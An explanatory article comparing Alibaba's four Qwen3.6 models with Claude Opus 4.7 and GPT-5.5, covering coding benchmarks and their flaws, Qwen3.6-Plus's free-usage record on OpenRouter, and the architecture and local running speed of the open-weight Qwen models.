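# Alibaba's four Qwen3.6 models of April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5

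## The six releases of April 2026 and the terms needed to compare them

In April 2026, three companies released six large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write text and computer code. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, released four models from one generation of its Qwen series: Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.6-27B. The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, respectively. All three companies presented their new models mainly as better at programming.

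Commentators, including the Korean outlet OhmyNews, thought April 2026 showed American labs building the strongest models while Chinese labs were taking the market. The claim about American labs depends on test scores and how reliable they are, and the claim about Chinese labs depends on how the market is defined.

### Tokens, windows and weights

Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and companies bill by the token. Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens that Claude Opus 4.7 reads and $25 per million it writes. Model families split text differently, so a million tokens may hold more text in one family than in another.

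The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. In a programming job, these include the instructions, the files the model has opened, the output of each command and the model's own working notes. Alibaba gave Qwen3.6-Plus a window of 1 million tokens so that it could work on a whole repository, the full set of files in a software project, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.6-Plus to Accelerate Agentic AI Deployment for Enterprises* (2026). People often use less than the advertised maximum. Alibaba ran its own bug-fixing tests with a window of 200,000 tokens, according to the footnotes to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Plus*.

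A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set in training that determine what it writes. If the weights are open, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Alibaba and much of the press call such models "open-source". A hosted model runs only on the servers of its maker or a partner, where customers send text in, get text back and pay for both. A company can also sell access to a model with open weights, as Alibaba does with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B under the name qwen3.6-flash. "35B-A3B" means that the model has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token, whereas Qwen3.6-27B uses all 27 billion.

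| Date (2026) | Model | Maker | Access | Context window, in tokens | Purpose, in the maker's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Qwen3.6-Plus | Alibaba | Hosted | 1 million | Programming and other multi-step work, including work from images |
| 16 April | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Alibaba | Open weights | 262,144 | Programming at a low computing cost |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Hosted | 1 million | Hard, long-running software engineering |
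| 20 April | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Alibaba | Hosted | 256,000 | Early version of Alibaba's next top model |
| 22 April | Qwen3.6-27B | Alibaba | Open weights | 262,144, extendable to 1,010,000 | Strong programming in a size that many developers can run |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Hosted | 1 million; 400,000 in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool | Programming, research and office work on a computer |

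Qwen (2026), the Alibaba team behind the models, lists 16 April for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 22 April for Qwen3.6-27B in its release log, and offers both under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use. Secondary pages date the 35B-A3B model anywhere from 2 April to 17 April, the date given in noze's *Qwen3.6*. Time zones may explain a day's difference, and the 2 April date may come from Qwen3.6-Plus, which was released that day. For Opus 4.7, Google Cloud's catalogue lists 15 April, while Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives 16 April. The least certain figure in the table is the context window of Qwen3.6-Max-Preview. Alibaba gave none in its announcement, and the figure of 256,000 tokens comes from a consultancy's page, DataNorth AI's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.6-Max-Preview*.

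### Agentic coding and the three tests

Agentic coding is programming in which the model plans, edits files, runs commands and corrects itself over many steps. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Releases Qwen 3.6-Plus AI Model With Enhanced Coding Capabilities* (2026) reports Alibaba's claim that Qwen3.6-Plus breaks a task down, writes and tests the code, and troubleshoots until the job is done.

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software, called the harness, to carry out its commands and report the results. The harness includes the tools and prompts the model gets, the time limit and the number of retries. It affects the score, and two companies testing on the same tasks rarely use the same one.

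**SWE-bench Verified** has 500 tasks from real open-source Python projects. OpenAI produced this version of the test in 2024 and described the procedure in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The model receives an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) and the project's code from before a programmer resolved it, and must write the change itself. The harness then runs two sets of tests hidden from the model. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is resolved. The second passes on the old code and should still pass after the change, so it catches damage to the rest of the program. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

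One of the tasks comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Its login function queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username, and the model has to stop this. The two-line human fix makes the function return immediately if the username or password is missing.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this test for two reasons. The first was faulty tasks. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 had failed to solve reliably and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, so at least about a sixth of the whole test is faulty. In one task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the issue describes a single missing solution to an equation, but the hidden tests also check fixes for two other bugs that the issue doesn't mention. The second reason was that models could recall some of the answers. Given a fragment of the Django issue above, GPT-5.2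 reproduced the human fix, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did the same with other tasks. Scores therefore depend partly on whether a model saw the answers in training. Alibaba was still publishing its scores on the test in April.

**SWE-bench Pro** was meant to be harder than SWE-bench Verified and less likely to appear in training data. Deng, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, assembled 1,865 tasks from 41 projects (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). They published 731 tasks, held back 858 to check later whether models had merely adapted to the public ones, and took 276 from the private code of startups. The public tasks cover four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The reference solutions average 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change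 of only one or two lines.

The tasks require so much code that a model could easily solve the problem and still fail because it picked a different name for a function. Deng and colleagues therefore add a list of requirements to each issue and, where it matters, the names that the tests check for. If the task is to add a web interface that lets other programs use an application, for example, the requirements might give the address of each function and what it should do, and the model has to write the code. Scoring again depends on both kinds of hidden tests, and the result is the share of tasks solved at the first attempt. In September 2025 GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the startups' tasks. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of business code, but unfamiliarity could also explain it, since no model can have trained on the startups' private code.

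OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement in February but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. By then, the best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some tests are so strict that they reject correct work, while others check too little and accept incomplete work, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better. Alibaba corrected some of the faulty tasks itself, then ran its own models and its competitors' on the corrected set. Scores within one of Alibaba's tables are comparable in that respect, but scores published by OpenAI or Anthropic come from a slightly different test.

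**Terminal-Bench 2.0** tests whether a model can complete tasks on a computer's command line, where the user types instructions instead of clicking. It has 89 handwritten tasks. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each comes with an instruction, a container (a sealed-off computing environment), a set of tests and a worked solution. A typical task is compiling a program, which means turning source code into something that runs. The model has to type commands, read the error messages and try again. Other tasks involve training a small model, configuring a system or finding a security flaw. The tests check the result, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved, so each task is worth slightly more than one percentage point.

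The harness matters a great deal here. For its own runs, Alibaba used Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard agent, allowed three hours per task and averaged five runs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 82.7% for GPT-5.5, measured in a research environment with reasoning effort set to "xhigh". *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 with unmodified Terminus-2 solved 21 of the 36 tasks it was given, or 58.3%, out of 89 in the full benchmark. The sample is small and other settings may have differed, so this result does not refute OpenAI's figure. But the 24-point gap between the two results for the same model is larger than the 13-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenAI's table. Deng and colleagues saw something similar on SWE-bench Pro, where one of the two harnesses they tried handled changes to several files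 poorly and produced low scores.

### The three companies at the end of March

At the end of March, OpenAI's main model was GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's was Claude Opus 4.6, which had the same price as its successor, Opus 4.7. The two models have similar scores on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines the results of many benchmarks. GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, scores 160, and Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, scores 156.

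Alibaba released the first Qwen3.5 model, with open weights and 397 billion parameters, on 16 February, and smaller ones followed until 2 March. In the comparison that accompanies Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B*, the 397-billion-parameter model scores 50.9% on SWE-bench Pro and 52.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. OpenAI reports 57.7% and 75.1% for GPT-5.4. Even with a generous allowance for different harnesses and Alibaba's corrections, Alibaba was behind OpenAI, and much further behind on command-line tasks than on bug fixing.

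It had also just lost the engineer most closely associated with the series. Junyang Lin, Qwen's technical lead, resigned on 3 March, according to TechNode's *Qwen technical lead Lin Junyang leaves Alibaba, sources say* (2026). Early the next day he announced on X, "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026) reports that several members of the team resigned around the same time. The head of post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and use tools, had left on 2 March, and the head of Qwen's coding team had gone to Meta in January.

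*Qwen AI Head Quits, Taking Alibaba's Top AI Staff Departures to Three* (Zhang, 2026) links Lin's exit to a reorganisation. Qwen had run the stages of training within one unit. Alibaba's laboratory planned to split the work among separate teams for pre-training (the long first stage of learning from bulk data), post-training, text and multimodal models, which would have left Lin with less to manage. Lin thought the people responsible for different stages should work more closely together.

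Money was the other source of tension. Zhang cites analysts who pointed out that open weights had won Qwen a large following among developers but limited what Alibaba could earn by selling access. A developer who can run the model at home doesn't need to pay Alibaba for it. This does not establish that Lin left over revenue.

The company needed the income. *Alibaba unveils third closed-source AI model in focus on profit* (Ding, 2026) reports that its e-commerce business was weak, and that in March it raised prices for cloud and storage services by as much as 34% and launched Wukong, a service that automates office tasks for corporate customers. Hosted models were part of the same effort. Alibaba had withheld the weights of its top-tier models since late 2025, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, but it now released hosted models in quick succession. On 31 March it released Qwen3.5-Omni,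 which handles speech and images as well as text, and it upgraded its image generator at about the same time. On 2 April it released Qwen3.6-Plus, its third hosted release in three days, and promised that some smaller models of the new generation would still have open weights.

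## Qwen3.6-Plus: a hosted model and its record day on OpenRouter

Qwen3.6-Plus accepts text, images and video, and produces only text. Alibaba released it on 2 April 2026 through Model Studio, where its cloud customers rent models, and through its chatbot, Qwen Chat. Alibaba Cloud said the company also planned to build the model into Wukong, its office-automation service, and the Qwen app.

Qwen3.6-Plus can read images, and Alibaba claims that it can turn a screenshot, a product prototype or a hand-drawn sketch of a web page into working code for that page. It can also look at a screen and choose the next step, which an agent needs to do to operate ordinary software. Outside programming, Alibaba suggested uses such as reading dense documents, analysing long videos and automating inspections.

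Alibaba's launch post gives no parameter count and few details of the model's design. The best public description is a single sentence on the model's OpenRouter page, *Qwen* (2026), which describes a hybrid of linear attention and sparse mixture-of-experts routing. OpenRouter is a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models.

Attention is the step that determines which earlier tokens matter for the current one. Standard attention compares every token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the work. A full window of 1 million tokens requires about 500 billion comparisons. Linear attention instead adds each token to a fixed-size running summary and uses that, so the work grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The summary loses detail, so designers often combine linear attention with some standard attention layers, and "hybrid"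 may refer to such a combination here.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, so it needs less computing per token than its total size suggests. Both techniques make long inputs cheaper to process, which matters to a company that hosts the model for customers. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the Qwen team had named cheaper serving as an advantage of mixture-of-experts when it released Qwen3.5.

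### Keeping earlier reasoning

Qwen3.6-Plus can write out its reasoning before it answers. Like other language models, it has no memory between requests, so the user's software resends the conversation each time. By default, Alibaba's service keeps only the reasoning the model has written since the user's latest message. A new option, preserve_thinking, keeps all of it.

Suppose a user asks the model to speed up a slow database query. The model considers adding an index, concludes that this would slow down another part of the program, and rewrites the query instead. The user then asks for more speed. By default, the model's context still includes the rewritten query but no longer includes the reason for rejecting the index. The model may use tokens repeating the same reasoning, or add the index after all. Alibaba Cloud recommends the option for agentic work because it can make decisions more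 consistent and, in many cases, reduces the total number of tokens. Alibaba gave no figures for either effect.

The option makes no difference to a job that runs from start to finish on one instruction, because the default already keeps the reasoning from one command to the next. It matters when the user adds corrections or further requests. The old reasoning takes up space in the context window, and the model has to process it again with every request. Caching, in which the service stores text it has already processed, makes this cheaper. OpenRouter lists cached input at $0.0325 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal price. Whether the option makes a job cheaper depends on how much repeated reasoning it prevents.

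### Running Qwen inside Claude Code

Programs use a hosted model through an API, which sets the format for requests and replies. Alibaba's service accepts both OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, so developers can connect software written for GPT or Claude models to Qwen without rewriting it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line programming tool, is one example. A user installs it as usual and then changes four settings. Two of them name the models for the main work and for small, quick jobs, and Alibaba's instructions set both to Qwen3.6-Plus. The other two are the address of Alibaba's server and an Alibaba access key. Claude Code then looks the same as before, but it sends its requests to Alibaba, which also collects the payment.

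This makes Qwen easy both to try and to leave, because developers can keep the harness they know and replace only the model. However, the compatibility covers only the format of the messages, and a harness that Anthropic developed for Claude may not suit another company's model as well. Alibaba still used Claude Code as the harness for one of its own tests, allowing up to 900 turns. It also listed other tools that work with the model, including Cline, Kilo Code and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines.

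### Test scores

Alibaba's model solved 78.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, according to OpenRouter's page. Alibaba ran the test in its own harness, which gave the model a command line and file-editing tools. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, measured 73.4% on a test it lists only as SWE-bench. If this is the same set of 500 tasks, the difference is 27 tasks. The harness could explain that difference, but the score has limited value anyway because OpenAI had found that some tasks were faulty and that models remembered some answers.

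Alibaba ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with 32 processors, 48 gigabytes of memory and the three-hour limit. Outside testers have since used a revised version, Terminal-Bench 2.1. OpenRouter's list of outside results gives Qwen3.6-Plus 61.4% in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis and 53.2% in tests by Vals AI. The eight-point gap is another example of how much results on this benchmark vary between testers.

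Alibaba wrote that the model "closely matches industry leaders" at repairing code. The leader in its comparison was Claude Opus 4.5, although Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 eight weeks earlier. Constellation Research's *Alibaba's Qwen launches new flagship LLM with Qwen 3.6-Plus* (2026) also placed the scores in the range of Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.5. Alibaba's figures therefore suggest that the model had roughly caught up with Anthropic's previous top model, but they don't show how far it was behind the current one.

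Some of the comparisons with Opus 4.5 were also uneven. On SkillsBench, Alibaba took Anthropic's score from the official leaderboard, which covers 87 tasks, but ran the other models on only 78 of them, leaving out those that depend on external services. On NL2Repo, it also took the Opus score from the leaderboard and ran the other models itself. Two other tests, QwenClawBench and QwenWebBench, were Alibaba's own. QwenWebBench covers web pages, games and animations. Software displays each result, and another AI model judges the code and appearance.

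Users' votes on Arena, a site where people compare the output of different models, gave some support to Alibaba's claims. The preview version ranked first among Chinese models for programming and lifted Alibaba to second place among all AI developers, according to a China News Service article on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网), *阿里千问3.6Plus大模型登顶全球模型调用排行榜首* (2026).

Qwen3.6-Plus did much worse on larger jobs. Vals AI measured 86.0% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained problems like those in programming competitions, but only 25.6% on Vibe Code Bench, where the model has to build a whole application from a written description, and 11.1% on a test of code migration. These tests differ in difficulty, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a high score on short, well-defined problems is a poor guide to whether the model can complete a large project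 alone, the ability Alibaba was advertising.

### The record day

OpenRouter offered a free preview of the model from 30 March, three days before the official launch, and a free version of the finished model from 2 April. Within two days of the launch, OpenRouter announced that Qwen3.6-Plus had handled more than 1.4 trillion tokens in a single day, more than any model before it on the platform. It was the first to pass 1 trillion, according to Zhitong's *Alibaba-W rose over 7% in the afternoon* (2026).

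Qwen3.6-Plus set the record on either 3 or 4 April. CCPIT's *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026), which reprints an article from the state-run Global Times, gives Saturday, 4 April. The China News Service article describes the model as one day old when it reached the top of the daily list, which suggests Friday, 3 April.

OpenRouter's pages show daily or weekly use, and stored copies of them give a rough picture of how it developed:

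| Date (2026) | Version | Price per million tokens, input / output | Use shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | Preview | Free | 8.88 billion input tokens in a day |
| 2 April | Preview | Free | 188 billion input tokens in a day |
| 2 April | Finished model | Free | 37.6 billion input tokens in a day |
| 3 or 4 April | Finished model | Free | More than 1.4 trillion tokens in a day |
| 6 April | Finished model | Free | 801 billion input tokens in a day |
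| 28 April | Finished model | $0.325 / $1.95 | 1.99 billion input tokens in a day |
| 8 June | Finished model | $0.325 / $1.95 | 383 billion tokens in a week |

Some of the daily figures probably cover only part of a day. China News Service put the increase on the record day at 711%, which implies about 170 billion tokens the day before. The figure for 2 April is far lower, at 37.6 billion, and the model only appeared on OpenRouter that evening, Chinese time. The figure for 28 April may also be too low because it covers only part of the day.

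In the week from 30 March to 5 April, the free version processed 4.6 trillion tokens and the preview another 1.64 trillion, according to CCPIT. Together they accounted for about 23% of OpenRouter's 27 trillion tokens that week. The finished model was available for only four of the seven days.

Nearly all of this was text that the model read. On 6 April, OpenRouter counted 801 billion input tokens, 9.04 billion reasoning tokens and 5.09 billion tokens of finished output, or about 57 tokens read for each one written. Agentic work produces such a ratio because the harness sends the conversation back to the model at every step. A job that begins with 50,000 tokens of code and takes 20 steps uses at least a million input tokens, most of them repeated. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told the Global Times that agents can use several times as many tokens per task as ordinary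 chat. The 1.4 trillion total therefore doesn't indicate how many people used the model or how many jobs it finished, because a few thousand busy agents could use more tokens than a far larger number of people asking questions.

The version of Qwen3.6-Plus that set the record was free, so the China News Service article was wrong to treat this record as a measure of real demand on the grounds that the ranking counts tokens for which developers and companies pay "真金白银", or hard cash. The record does show that many developers were willing to connect the model to their tools and give it large amounts of work when it was free. They probably found it useful for some of that work, since a free model that failed at everything would hardly have stayed at the top of the daily list for four days.

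The preview's page carried a notice that prompts and replies could be used to improve the model. A coding agent's prompts include whatever files it has opened, so a company that tried the model on its own software could be handing over its source code. The notice was missing from an early copy of the 2 April page, but OpenRouter was displaying it by 6 April. People who began using the finished model on its first day may not have known that their data could be used this way.

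Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose by more than 7% during the day on 8 April. Zhitong presented Qwen3.6-Plus's first place in OpenRouter's weekly ranking as the news behind the rise, but offered no evidence beyond the timing.

### Use after the free period

The free period probably ended in the second week of April. AI Viewer's *Qwen* (2026), a page on a site that collects model listings, still showed a price of zero when it was last updated on 8 April. By 28 April, a copy of OpenRouter's page showed the paid version. OpenRouter has kept the free listing online, but in December it no longer listed a company running the model at that price.

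Figures for the week of 13 to 19 April suggest that most of the free use had already ended. Coinlive names the four Chinese models among OpenRouter's nine most-used that week, none of them from Alibaba. Qwen3.6-Plus, which handled 4.6 trillion tokens in its first four days, must therefore have handled less that week than the seventh-placed model, which handled 0.961 trillion.

Much of the lost use doesn't seem to have moved to other models. OpenRouter's total fell from 27 trillion tokens in the week of the record to 20.6 trillion in the week of 13 April. The drop of 6.4 trillion is close to the 6.24 trillion that the two free Qwen versions had handled together. Use of other models rose and fell in the meantime, so the match could be partly a coincidence, but it fits the idea that developers ran jobs because the models were free and stopped when they would have had to pay.

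A copy of OpenRouter's page on another site ranks the model 31st for the week on 12 May. OpenRouter's own page also shows a decline. In early June, Qwen3.6-Plus handled 383 billion tokens in a week, which is about 55 billion a day, or 4% of the record. It then cost $0.325 per million input tokens and $1.95 per million output tokens, which OpenRouter marked as a 35% discount, so the regular prices would be $0.50 and $3. Charging even a low price evidently reduced usage a lot compared with free access. Newer competitors could explain part of the decline by June, but the model had dropped out of the top nine within about two weeks of its launch, when few of them existed.

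Alibaba closed its other main free route at about the same time. Qwen Code, its command-line programming tool, had given anyone with a Qwen account up to 1,000 free requests a day, an offer Alibaba advertised in the launch post for Qwen3.6-Plus. Alibaba cut the allowance to 100 requests a day on 13 April and ended the offer on 15 April, according to ai-suka's *Qwen Code Free Tier Discontinued* (2026), a post on a personal blog. Users could switch to a $50-a-month subscription or pay for access through Alibaba or another provider. The timing fits Alibaba's wider effort to earn more from its models.

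The paid model was still available on OpenRouter in November at the same price, and only Alibaba's own cloud was running it there. Customers paid an average of $0.175 per million input tokens, about half the listed price, because much of what they sent was cached.

Free access put another Chinese model at the top of OpenRouter's ranking three months later. In the week of 6 to 12 July, Hy3, from the internet company Tencent, came first with 6.13 trillion tokens while it was free for a limited time, the National Business Daily reported (宋, 2026, *连续七周增长！中国大模型周调用量达27.58万亿Token，是美国的四倍以上*). By then the platform was handling twice as many tokens as in early April, so Hy3's share was about 11%, half the share the two Qwen versions had reached.

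OpenRouter has since grown so much that Alibaba's record now looks small. Chu (2026) reports in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, processed 41 trillion tokens in one week in October. That is an average of almost 5.9 trillion a day, more than four times Qwen3.6-Plus's total on its best day.

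## Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-27B: the two downloadable models

Alibaba released two smaller Qwen3.6 models for free download in the same weeks that it ended free access to Qwen3.6-Plus. It published the weights of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 16 April and those of Qwen3.6-27B on 22 April. Both accept text, images and video, produce text, and can either reason before they answer or reply at once. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model and runs several times faster than Qwen3.6-27B, a dense model that scores higher on most tests.

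### How the two designs process a token

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Both models use the same attention pattern, three layers of linear attention followed by one of standard attention, but their feed-forward parts differ.

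Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 40 layers, each with 256 experts and one additional shared expert, according to the copy of Alibaba's model card in Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-MTP-GGUF*. A token is a list of 2,048 numbers, and the feed-forward part handles it in four steps:

1. A router, which is a small matrix, uses those numbers to calculate a score for each of the 256 experts.
2. The layer picks the eight experts with the highest scores and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
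3. Each of the eight experts processes the token. So does the shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the scores.
4. The layer multiplies the eight results by their weights and adds them to the shared expert's result. In simplified form, the output for a token x is S(x) + g₁E₁(x) + … + g₈E₈(x), where S is the shared expert, E₁ to E₈ are the chosen experts and g₁ to g₈ are their weights.

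Each layer has its own router and experts, so the model chooses experts 40 times for every token. The routers learn to choose during training, along with the rest of the model. The experts seldom match subjects a person would recognise, such as law or Python.

Qwen3.6-27B has 64 layers and no routers, so every token goes through the same feed-forward matrices, which are much larger than a single expert. If the model uses the usual three matrices, the dimensions in QXA's copy of the model card imply about 267 million feed-forward parameters per layer, all used for every token. On the same assumption, each layer of the mixture-of-experts model has about 810 million parameters in its experts but uses only 28 million of them for any one token.

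### Computation and memory

Each active parameter takes about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B therefore needs about 6 billion operations per token and Qwen3.6-27B about 54 billion, nine times as many.

The mixture-of-experts design doesn't save memory, because the next token may need different experts, so they all have to stay loaded. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is faster than Qwen3.6-27B but has to keep 35 billion parameters in memory instead of 27 billion. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models, says of a similar model that computation depends on the active parameters and memory on the total.

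Alibaba published both models with 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Artificial Analysis counts 27.8 billion parameters in the dense 27B model, which matches the 55.6 GB download size that Willison reports. The mixture-of-experts 35B-A3B model takes up about 70 GB. Few personal computers have that much memory available, so most people run a quantized version, in which parameters are rounded to fit into fewer bits. The company Unsloth publishes 4-bit versions of 16.8 GB for the 27B model and 20.9 GB for the 35B-A3B model. These average nearly 5 bits per parameter because some parts of each model are kept at higher precision.

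The context takes up memory too. For every token in it, each standard attention layer stores two lists of numbers, whereas a linear attention layer keeps only its fixed-size summary. The dense 27B model has 16 standard attention layers, and the mixture-of-experts 35B-A3B model has 10, with shorter lists. Based on the model cards, the lists take up about 66 kilobytes per token in the 27B model and 20 in the 35B-A3B model at 16 bits per number. A full window of 262,144 tokens would add about 17 GB and 5 GB respectively. With 4-bit weights, the 27B model therefore needs less memory than the 35B-A3B model only up to about 90,000 tokens of context, which a long programming job can exceed.

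### Speed on personal computers

To write a token, the computer has to fetch all the active parameters from memory, and on most personal machines this takes longer than the arithmetic. Migdał (2026), in *Qwen3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, compared 8-bit versions of the two models on a MacBook M5 Max with 128 GB of memory. In llama.cpp, a free program for running models, the dense model wrote 18 tokens per second and the mixture-of-experts model 93. At 8 bits the dense model has about 27 GB of weights, so the laptop was reading nearly 500 GB per second. The mixture-of-experts model has about a ninth as many active parameters but was only about five times as fast, probably because some of the work for each token takes the same time however few experts are active.

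Both models also support multi-token prediction, in which a small added component guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. This raised the dense model's speed to 32 tokens per second and the mixture-of-experts model's to 105, narrowing the latter's speed advantage to about threefold. The dense model probably gained proportionally more because it reads its weights once to check several guesses, while the guessed tokens in a mixture-of-experts model go to different experts, which the computer must also fetch.

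A dedicated graphics card has faster memory. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis describes running the 27B model at a small software company on an RTX 6000 Pro, a card with 96 GB of memory. The card cost about $12,000, and its price had risen to about $15,400 a couple of months later.

| Computer | Model and version | Tokens written per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
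| MacBook Pro M5, 128 GB | 27B, 4-bit | 26 | Willison |
| MacBook M5 Max, 128 GB | 27B, 8-bit | 18, or 32 with multi-token prediction | Migdał |
| MacBook M5 Max, 128 GB | 35B-A3B, 8-bit | 93, or 105 with multi-token prediction | Migdał |
| PC with an RTX 5090, 32 GB | 27B, 6-bit | 50 | A user quoted by Migdał |
| PC with an RTX 6000 Pro, 96 GB | 27B, 8-bit | 67, or 130–200 with multi-token prediction | Ellis |

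Cheaper machines can run the models too. Willison wrote on the forum Hacker News that the 4-bit 27B model used only about 20 GB of his laptop's memory and should run on a 32 GB machine.

Reading speed matters as much as writing speed for a coding agent, because it reads far more text than it writes. The software company JetBrains found this when it built a version of its coding agent Junie that runs the 4-bit 27B model on M5 MacBooks. JetBrains' *How We Optimized the Qwen 3.6 Model for Our Junie Agent* (2026) gives a reading speed of about 650 tokens per second on an M5, against 3,700 on an RTX 5090. At those speeds, 50,000 tokens of code take 77 seconds on the laptop and 14 on the graphics card. Quantization sped up writing but not reading, because the software converted the weights back to 16 bits before the calculations. JetBrains switched some of these calculations to 8 bits, which made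 reading about 40% faster. It also changed Junie to keep files in the context from one task to the next, so the model doesn't have to reread them.

JetBrains also switched off the model's reasoning. This cut its output tokens by half to two-thirds and made tasks about twice as fast. JetBrains reported an "insignificant effect on quality" but published no scores. It chose Qwen3.6-27B over the newer Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August, because the newer model works badly without reasoning and sometimes repeats the same command forever. With reasoning on, the newer model was about four times slower.

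### Alibaba's scores and the claim to beat a 397B model

Alibaba tested the two models the same way as Qwen3.6-Plus, with its own corrections to SWE-bench Pro. The table adds two models from the previous generation. SkillsBench tests agents that use packaged sets of instructions.

| Test | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.0% | 76.2% | 73.4% | 77.2% |
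| SWE-bench Pro | 51.2% | 50.9% | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 41.6% | 52.5% | 51.5% | 59.3% |
| SkillsBench | 27.2% | 30.0% | 28.7% | 48.2% |

Qwen3.6-27B scores higher than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on all four tests, by about four points on the two bug-fixing tests, eight on Terminal-Bench and nearly 20 on SkillsBench. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, roughly matches the older dense 27B model with a ninth of the computation per token. It is slightly behind on bug fixing and ten points ahead on Terminal-Bench.

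Alibaba Cloud made a bolder claim for Qwen3.6-27B, that it beats Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on every major coding benchmark. The older model was the flagship of Alibaba's previous open-weight generation, and its files take up 807 GB. The evidence from SWE-bench Verified is very weak. Qwen3.6-27B scored 77.2% and the older model 76.2%, a difference of five tasks out of 500. In the case most favourable to Alibaba, the two models had the same result on the other 495 tasks. Even then, if they were equally good, all five remaining tasks would favour the same model by chance one time in 16. The models probably disagreed on many more tasks, which makes a net lead of five even less meaningful.

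The 2.6-point lead on SWE-bench Pro could also be due to chance. The 6.8-point lead on Terminal-Bench is only about six of the 89 tasks. Alibaba averaged five runs, which reduces the effect of luck in any one run, but a different set of 89 tasks could still give a different gap. The best evidence is the 18-point lead on SkillsBench, which is about 14 of 78 tasks.

The smaller model also leads on the other six programming tests on the model card, and leading on all ten is unlikely to be luck. However, Alibaba chose and ran the tests, and created two of them. Its figures make it likely that the 27B model is at least as good at programming as the 397B model, but the size of any lead is uncertain.

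Although the 27B model's files are about a fifteenth of the size of the 397B model's, it does about 60% more computation per token, because the 397B model is a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. For someone who wants to run a model at home, the saving in memory is what matters.

Outside programming, the larger model keeps its lead. It scores higher on all four of the card's tests of general knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, it scores 28.7% to the smaller model's 24.0%. On SimpleVQA, which asks short factual questions about images, it scores 67.1% to 56.1%. A model stores facts in its parameters, so a smaller model has less room for them. This matters less in programming, where the agent can look up much of what it needs in the project's files.

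### Willison's pelicans

Simon Willison has for years asked new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, an image format written as code, which language models can produce without an image generator. *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican* (Willison, 2026) describes how he gave the task to the Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, the day both were released. He ran the 20.9 GB version of the Qwen model on his MacBook and used Opus 4.7 over the internet.

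Qwen drew a bicycle with a correctly shaped frame, and Opus got the frame wrong. Willison reran Opus at its highest reasoning setting, and it got the frame wrong in a different way. He briefly suspected that Alibaba had trained its model on his test, so he tried one of his backup tests, a flamingo on a unicycle. He preferred Qwen's drawing again, partly because of a comment about the bird's sunglasses in the image's code. He called Opus's flamingo competent but dull.

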